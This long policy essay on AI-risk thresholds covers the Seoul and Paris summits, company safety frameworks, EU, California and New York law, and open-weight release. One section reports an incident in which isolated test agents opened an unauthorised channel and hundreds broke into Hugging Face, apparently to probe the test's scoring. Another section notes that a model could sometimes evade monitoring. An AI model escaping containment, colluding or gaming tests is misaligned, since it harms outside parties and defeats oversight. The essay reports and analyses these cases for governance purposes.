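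Work stalled at the point where someone had to replace an adjective with a number, as the pessimistic account of vague wording predicts. Hidden political disagreement is only one possible cause. The experts in the OECD survey answered anonymously and had no national position to defend, yet Schuett and colleagues still found them divided over exactly how to set the different kinds of threshold. Ministers in Seoul had also made nobody responsible for the draft, and the agenda had passed to France, whose officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics in Paris.

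### The oversight wording applied to a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had called for international agreement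 on red lines at the time of the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly reported.

Much of this matches paragraph 1.4, and an official who read the paragraph that month would have had good grounds for placing the incident under it. The agents got round a safeguard, their isolation. Nobody had authorised the channel, so the incident is evidence of a propensity as well as a capability.

Governments could still disagree about how to classify the incident. The testers had set the agents a hacking task, so one government might conclude that the agents did the assigned work in the wrong place and that OpenAI had contained them poorly, while another might conclude that the models ignored a limit. The break-in itself, the part that affected an outside company, matches neither of the dangers ministers described. The wording on oversight would hardly apply if the agents had attacked Hugging Face in full view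 of their testers and with every safeguard intact.

There is also no set level at which evasion becomes severe. A government could treat any escape from a test environment as severe, or only escapes by models that people are unable to stop. OpenAI did move to contain these agents, so they might not meet the second standard. The phrase "without appropriate mitigations" does not settle the matter, because when a safeguard fails, one official can conclude that the risk is severe and another that the safeguard was not appropriate.

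METR's figures don't settle the question either. The agents were communicating, so their choices were not independent, and the attack may be closer to a single event than to 700. The 58% rate (700 out of 1,200) is therefore not a reliable measure of propensity. To measure that, testers would have to restart the exercise many times and count the runs that end in a break-out. One break-out in 100 runs would suggest a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Governments would need to agree beforehand on the number of runs, whether the agents may communicate, and how clearly to tell them where the limits are.

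Even if a government classified the incident as severe, the Seoul statement would not oblige it to act. It would not have to request a report, order a new test or tell the other signatories what it had concluded. Ministers recognised a role in setting frameworks for models that are commercially or publicly available, so it is doubtful whether that role extends to a model still being tested before release. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the incident, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the statement offers no standard for judging whether that was long enough.

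## The thresholds that companies and national laws wrote instead

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own thresholds for severe risk, a day before ministers in Seoul promised to work on common ones. Nine of the companies were based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu AI (China). Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments although China's government endorsed neither of the Seoul texts. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies joined later: Magic and NVIDIA, both American, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

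### What the companies promised

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep a risk below its threshold.

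That duty is stronger than anything the governments accepted in Seoul. But the companies did not describe any dangers, while the ministers had described two. Each company decides which risks are severe. It can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or "other relevant risk factors". It takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate". Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. A company could therefore meet its commitment by setting a threshold that its models were unlikely ever to reach.

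The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the companies define using the Bletchley wording but omitting the word "today's". A developer whose models have fallen behind can therefore argue that it has nothing to assess. Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

This arrangement was defensible in 2024 because companies had the test results and could start at once, and their separate attempts might show which kind of threshold works before governments fixed one in law. That argument depends on outsiders being able to compare the thresholds and see whether companies keep to them.

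### Who kept the promise

By September 2024, four companies had published frameworks and 13 signatories had yet to publish the ones they had promised, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11, including a draft from xAI. NVIDIA later published one, bringing the total to 12.

Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had published no safety framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. That leaves IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul but appear on neither of that study's lists.

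Companies did not always make their thresholds firmer between the draft and final versions of their frameworks. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber tests, and the final framework, published that August, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence but not xAI's reasons.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories against the Seoul commitments on 19 February 2025, nine days after the Paris summit opened. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part. Anthropic received the best grade, a B−. In its press release, reproduced in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group described the commitments as a promise to adopt "red line" policies.

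Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, used a much harder standard. They scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and G42 24%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so immature science can't fully explain the low scores.

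Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on dangerous capabilities. None stated the largest risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, which the OECD's expert survey called a risk threshold. The companies also chose different dangers. Cohere rejected nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication as too poorly studied, although the ministers in Seoul had included self-replication among their examples.

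The scores should be read with some caution, since SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and other assessments rank the companies differently because they also count research and published test results. Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company follows it, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell. It names Anthropic and G42 as the two companies that had promised outside reviews.

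In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China had organised. They promised dedicated safety teams and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They did not promise thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments, which neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed.

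### Four definitions of a dangerous cyberattack

Most frameworks cover cyberattacks, which the Seoul ministers left out of their description of severe risks. The table compares four frameworks as they stood in 2025. OpenAI's entry comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the others come from the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | What the company must then do |
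|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Secure the model, and add safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | With no human intervention, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems; or it invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
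| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network | Stop development if mitigations fail |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a level with a "heightened risk of severe harm", terms that the company leaves undefined | Raise security to a recommended level; safeguards on release "may include" various measures |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | It "may temporarily fully shut down" the system if the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

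Suppose a new model can break into a well-protected company network on its own, but a rival's model already on the market can do the same. OpenAI would probably rate the new model High. Meta could conclude that it does not "uniquely enable" the attack. xAI would need an estimate of deaths or damage, which a test of hacking skill alone can't provide.

The companies' thresholds for weapons also differ, because they use different baselines. To reach OpenAI's High level in biology, a model must give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the test was whether attackers could get help that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools", which improve every year. Both definitions are more specific than the ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist", but neither quantifies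 the help.

### The first model that OpenAI rated Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, the model also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

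The evidence is serious, but OpenAI did not publish a score at which a model becomes Critical. Its definition requires unknown flaws in "many" critical systems or new kinds of attack, and someone has to decide how many systems are enough. Another company with the same results could have reported that its model was just below the threshold.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards for this level. In August, while it thought Astra might be Critical, the company paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large training run until 28 August, announced the rating on 1 September, and began releasing the model on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

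No outside body had the authority to rule on whether this satisfied the duty to halt. OpenAI continued the smaller-scale work before settling on the rating, and also decided for itself which safeguards were adequate. It was rewriting the framework at the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite in mid-August and put the extra computing needed for new monitoring at about 20%. Much of the old document dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

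Astra's safety tests show why an agreed standard would matter. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests that testers had designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still got past its refusals. Stelling and colleagues give an attack success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable standard, and found no company that had a measurable standard. Astra would fail the 1% standard if judged on refusals alone. OpenAI also relies on other safeguards, including monitoring, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to.

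The threshold probably affected OpenAI's decisions, since the company delayed work and restricted access to the model. How much is hard to say, because the Hugging Face break-in came just before, and OpenAI linked the two-week pause to that incident. The company later brought in more outside scrutiny, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before each stage of development and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back.

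### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

Anthropic, the highest scorer in SaferAI's study, changed its policy in the other direction. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

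The change extended an existing exception. In the 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in OpenAI's framework and warned that such clauses make safety depend on what the industry does instead of on the risk.

The reasoning behind the exception has some merit. If a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may build the same model a few months later, and the world gains little. But every company near the front can make this argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none will stop. Governments have good reason to want a threshold that applies to all of them, because it would remove this excuse.

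The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competition, but they let companies change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic could therefore argue that a published revision complies with them. A critic could reply that this flexibility does not extend to abandoning the central promise, which is not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control. The commitments do not name anyone to settle the dispute.

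### The numbers that lawmakers chose

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written definitions of risk into law. The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, use the term "catastrophic risk".

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities"; the Act presumes these above 10²⁵ operations of training | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
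| Harm that counts | A significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society; no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish a framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
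| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. California's maximum fine for one violation would be 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers.

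Training computation gives a clear answer but measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the result. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations faces the EU's presumption of systemic risk and is not a frontier model at all in California. The European rule is more flexible. A developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that has them. (The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk.)

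The definitions of harm differ more. Suppose a model autonomously carries out a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property at a power company. That exceeds the damage thresholds in California's law and xAI's framework. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the attack falls far below that threshold. The company says its safeguards also address smaller harms. In Europe, officials would have to decide whether the impact on the market was significant.

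If a criminal instead directed the model step by step and did the same damage, the attack would probably fall outside California's definition, which covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The EU's definition has no such condition. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, lists "cyber offence" as one of four specified systemic risks, along with loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

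None of these laws states which result on which test makes a model dangerous. California requires large developers to define their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the EU code asks signatories to define measurable "risk tiers". Companies still choose their thresholds, but the laws require them to record these in a public or official document and add a penalty. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

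Companies have also begun writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks as one category, which it calls "systemic". OpenAI says this document applies relevant parts of its main policy to specific legal obligations, while some of its internal practices go further than the law requires. A regulator may therefore be able to enforce only the narrower document. If so, a company could weaken the promises in its better-known policy without breaking the law.

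### What the summits can take credit for

The companies took their definition of frontier AI from Bletchley. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act refers to "international approaches" and repeats the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

Companies began publishing frameworks before the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that the Seoul commitments drew on these two and on Google DeepMind's. OpenAI (2025) pointed to its 2023 framework when it reported on its progress for the Paris summit. Other Seoul promises resemble those seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, before any summit. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage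 frontier AI risks* (2024) lists information-sharing and using AI to address "society's greatest challenges" among the White House promises, and both reappear in the Seoul commitments in nearly the same words.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would therefore probably have had frameworks without the Seoul summit. For most of the others, the summit's deadline looks decisive. The number of published frameworks rose from four in September 2024 to eleven by the following March, with new ones from companies including Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft, and the deadline is the simplest explanation for so many appearing in so few months. Some of these companies might have followed their competitors anyway, since the practice was already spreading a little. Magic, for example, published a framework before it joined the commitments.

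The numbers in the laws came from outside the summits. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ that December, five months before the Seoul summit, while completing a law that the Commission had proposed in 2021. In February 2024, California's legislature had a bill that would have required written safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September and signed SB 53 a year later. Seoul may have helped indirectly, since lawmakers could more easily require frameworks once a dozen companies had shown that they could write one.

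The law may also apply to companies that ignored the Seoul deadline. Mistral AI published no framework by the end of 2025, but it has signed the EU's code of practice. If it develops a model with systemic risk, it must give a framework to the EU's AI Office, though not necessarily to the public.

None of the company thresholds or legal definitions came from the ministers' promise to propose common ones. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on common capability thresholds and to prove before crossing each one that their safeguards were good enough, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It proposed perplexity, a statistic of how well a model predicts text, as one measure of progress, and reliable monitoring as the condition for passing the first threshold. OpenAI argued that shared rules would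 keep cautious companies from losing ground to their rivals, and said its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

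## Paris, February 2025: broad wording that the United States and Britain declined

The ministers who met in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. France, which hosted the summit with India as co-chair, had other priorities. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, and the emphasis moved from safety to "action", which mostly meant adopting AI and investing in it. The resulting statement covers far more subjects than the Bletchley Declaration but contains much less about danger.

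### Six priorities and one named risk

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final text with a list of 58 countries. (The French presidency's copy also numbers 58, but it counts Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia.) The signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
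- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs and growth
- sustainability
- international coordination of governance

The Paris statement uses the word "risks" once, where the signatories promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". Governments at Bletchley had also raised disinformation, but the Paris signatories omitted their concerns about biotechnology, cybersecurity and loss of control, as well as the Seoul ministers' descriptions of weapons and evasion of oversight. They commended both earlier summits and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there", but left out the promise to propose thresholds.

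Of the five parts of a full definition, the statement gives only a name for the risk to information integrity. It is no more precise about the new subjects. On energy, the signatories recorded a discussion and welcomed an observatory, and on jobs they supported a network of observatories. They gave no figure for excessive energy use or for the company market share that would count as concentration.

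The statement favours openness, which the Bletchley text does not mention. It lists solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" among the summit's principles. A government could read this as support for open-weight release or, because of the phrase about compliance, as permission to restrict it.

### How little the draft changed

A few days before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January. The final version is almost identical. The drafters filled in the number of countries taking part, numbered the paragraphs and added footnotes, one of which names the founding members of a new platform for public-interest AI. Both versions contain the same errors. They say the work on jobs is to happen "though the creation of network of Observatories", and a missing comma makes it sound as if market concentration were driving industrial recovery.

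One sentence did change between versions. In the copy that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, participants claimed to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The leaked draft and the final text instead have a weaker sentence that only takes note of discussions in other forums. EU member states had apparently approved the version with the mapping claim on 6 February, so someone changed the text after their vote.

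The severe risks were already missing from the draft on 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office. His officials may have asked for their removal. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in the Times that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. But the final text refers to both the environment and the UN, so the Americans were not dictating it. French priorities are the likelier explanation. Transformer reported that the summit's French chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

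### Two refusals

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The closest to an official explanation is the vice-president's speech to the summit. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would pursue growth that favours workers. He also attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its GDPR, which covers personal data.

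These points explain American policy better than they explain the refusal to sign, since the Paris statement imposes no regulations. The complaint about ideological bias comes closest to explaining the refusal. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* suggests that some may see such bias in the statement's calls for AI to be inclusive and to follow international frameworks.

Press reports give the more specific American objections. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* reproduces that report. Politico, as relayed in heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, pointed to the wording on sustainable and inclusive AI. A Times report reproduced on Storyfa adds that the United States had pushed to remove such language,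 along with the reference to international frameworks. All of this wording was in the January draft and stayed in the final text. PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025) cites a Reuters source close to the organisers who had expected the refusal, so France probably knew that keeping the wording would lead to it.

Vance called for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, so the American refusal was not a rejection of all international rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) notes that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at that point. They did so later, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of an American speech in New Delhi.

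Britain's stated reasons for declining differed from the reported American ones. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it evidently did not share the reported American objection to environmental language. Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

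An unnamed person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about too little clarity. An unnamed British source told Reuters that the country had been unable to amend some of the language.

Many observers suspected that Britain was following Washington. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the United States declined, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether the government objected to any part of the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it difficult to tell what the government disagreed with. Downing Street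 denied following Washington and said the decision was about "our own national interest", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

Britain may have objected to what the Paris text left out, which would explain Birtwistle's puzzle. The text omits the dangers in biotechnology and cybersecurity that Britain had included in its Bletchley declaration 15 months earlier. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Britain's complaint about governance is less convincing, because at Bletchley it had been content with a text that repeatedly used the qualifier "as appropriate". Even if the security complaint was sincere, Britain may also have wanted to stay close to the United States, which had just announced steel tariffs that would affect Britain.

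### Why China, India and France endorsed it

Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing gave a general reason for China's signing, saying it wanted to work with other countries on AI security and promote a "community with a shared future for mankind", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. The text also contained much of what China's vice-minister had asked for at Bletchley, including attention to development and support for open models. China presents open-source AI as a way to spread its benefits worldwide, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

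Endorsing open models now also suited China commercially, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had made a successful new reasoning model freely available a month earlier. Vance, quoted by DW, warned that partnering with such cheap options "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Signing also let China side with most of Europe on a text that the United States had refused. No Chinese official seems to have given that as a motive, but it would have been an obvious attraction.

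India had helped to write the agenda and was expected to host the next summit. Abhishek Singh, the Indian co-chair of the working group on governance, and his French counterpart, Henri Verdier, said that governments had a responsibility to use AI to "foster a more equitable and just world". The summit statement was part of France's larger effort to present itself as Europe's leader in AI. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments around the summit. After the refusals became known, France tried to play down the statement's value, heise online reported.

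### What "human rights based" cost a signatory

China endorsed the Paris statement, which describes an approach that "will enable AI to be human rights based", while two democracies, the United States and Britain, declined. If different values kept democracies and autocracies from agreeing on AI, as people often assume, this wording should have driven China away. *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, repeats the human rights phrase.

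The phrase was easy to endorse because it requires nothing of signatories. It describes what an approach will make possible, without listing any rights or naming anyone to judge whether a system respects them. Human rights appear again later in the text, as one of many questions for "global reflection". A government that uses facial recognition to follow dissidents could endorse all of this and change nothing. If the statement had required signatories to let outside experts examine their police forces' AI systems and publish the results, China might well have refused to sign, and so might some of the democracies. China's signature is good evidence that vague language about rights does not keep governments from signing, but it does little to show that they agree about rights.

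The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" were apparently what made the statement hard for the United States to endorse. They create no more of a duty than "human rights based" does, but the Trump administration was campaigning against such language at home, and Tennison described its version of free speech as one that "blacklists these terms". Endorsing them would have embarrassed the administration before its own supporters. Chinese leaders face no opposition party that could hold a phrase about human rights against them. A government's willingness to endorse a non-binding phrase therefore seems to depend less on what the phrase requires than on who at home might object to it.

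Worldcrunch published a stronger claim, that the American problem was "the worldview" rather than the language. If so, deleting every offending word would not have won the endorsement. The reported American attempts to edit the text are some evidence against this, since a delegation that had already decided to refuse would have little reason to negotiate the wording. But the requests may have been made for show, and France never tested whether granting them would win the endorsement.

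Neither account of constructive ambiguity easily explains Britain's refusal. The British government had accepted more specific language in Seoul, but it declined the vaguer Paris text and gave the vagueness as one reason.

### Whether Paris abandoned safety

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Bradley complained that it had nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Another critic, a governance expert who spoke anonymously to Transformer, wanted governments only to say that they intended to prepare for the possibility that companies would build AGI (roughly, AI that matches people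 at most mental work) within a few years.

The organisers' best defence is in the statement by Singh and Verdier, who argue that AI raises questions of security, ethics, the environment, access, competition, language and much else, and that governance has to cover them all. They count voluntary commitments and open standards as governance, along with regulation, and consider public infrastructure and skills just as important as texts. They recommend building consensus on what needs governing before anyone designs a framework. They include safety among the issues, and warn that people could lose sight of its "fundamental requirements" in a frantic race.

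Paris's broader agenda was a reasonable response to the earlier complaint that Bletchley's was too narrow. A government worried about jobs or the survival of its languages had more reason to attend Paris than Bletchley.

But the drafters could have kept the thresholds within a broad agenda. One sentence extending the Seoul deadline would have been enough, and they included a passage looking forward to four other conferences. By the co-chairs' own account, the broad agenda also produced only "inconclusive" exchanges on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together. Two governments would need at least an answer to that question to classify the same model alike. The group never properly debated whether the world needs an overall system of AI governance, although both co-chairs thought that it does.

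People more concerned with present harms also had reason to be disappointed. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform promising, but he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to particular groups.

### What became of the Paris initiatives

Nine countries founded the platform for public-interest AI: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The other signatories praised it but did not join at the start. The platform, named Current AI, began with about $400 million in pledges. The International Energy Agency opened its observatory on AI and energy in April 2025. The statement gives no members, budget or starting date for the observatories on work, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

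France and two UN agencies also launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. It began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

The working group never published its main product, a review of governance initiatives around the world based on self-reports from the organisations running them. Singh and Verdier wrote that the rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify those reports, so they shared the review only with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the UN officials working on AI. That may also be why the sentence about mapping AI governance disappeared, though nobody has said so.

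The signatories reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI. The summit deserves little credit for either, because governments had already agreed to both in the UN's Global Digital Compact. France's practice of seating companies beside heads of government was more distinctive, and it continued at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a working lunch there between leaders and technology executives.

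After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. India still hosted the next summit a year later.

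## Open-weight models: the dispute over whether release adds to risk or reduces it

The governments that met at Bletchley Park left open-weight release out of their declaration, and those that met in Paris praised open models but did not address what a developer should do before publishing a dangerous one. Experts mostly agree on what a release changes technically but disagree about how much harm it adds. Governments also care about how much a country gains from a model that no foreign company can switch off.

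### What a release changes

A company that runs a closed model as a service can monitor users' requests, screen them with classifiers (programs that detect dangerous questions or answers), ban a user, repair a failed safeguard, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, as Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone can run a copy on a private machine and pass it on. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often reverse that training easily.

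An organisation that has a model's weights can run the model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work and pay only for the computing. No supplier can change or retire the copy it uses. Researchers can study the parameters directly, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's own. A ministry in Nairobi could adapt a downloaded model to Swahili and keep using it whatever happened to Kenya's relations with the United States or China. It would still depend on imported chips, though, and could not count on the developer to publish the next version.

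A developer that is unsure about a model has a reason to wait, because it cannot take back the weights once it publishes them. That reason is weaker if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, and waiting also delays the benefits for everyone who would have used the model well.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers argued in 2024 that this was the right quantity to measure, and that most existing studies of misuse were too incomplete to measure it. The US Commerce Department used the same concept in a report that July. The department found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

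The concept is sensible, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose that 12% of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory step with the help of a new open-weight model. This figure and those below are invented.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| An internet search | 5% | 7 percentage points |
| The best open-weight model already available | 10% | 2 points |
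| The leading closed model, with its safeguards working | 6% | 6 points |
| The leading closed model, with its safeguards bypassed | 20% | Nothing |

A developer could use the second or fourth baseline to defend the release, and a critic could use the first or third to attack it, even if both accept the same test results. The fourth baseline is reasonable only if the people most likely to do harm can get past the closed model's safeguards.

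The second baseline also moves with every release, so ten releases that each add 2 points would add 20 in total. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a policy that partly works this way. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, applied separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the best open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek can release it after the usual checks. A model that matches or beats the best open model, but not the best closed ones, needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee, according to Inc. Russia. If a model matches the best closed models in even one area, DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety below its red lines before it publishes the weights. It could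 still offer that model through its own website.

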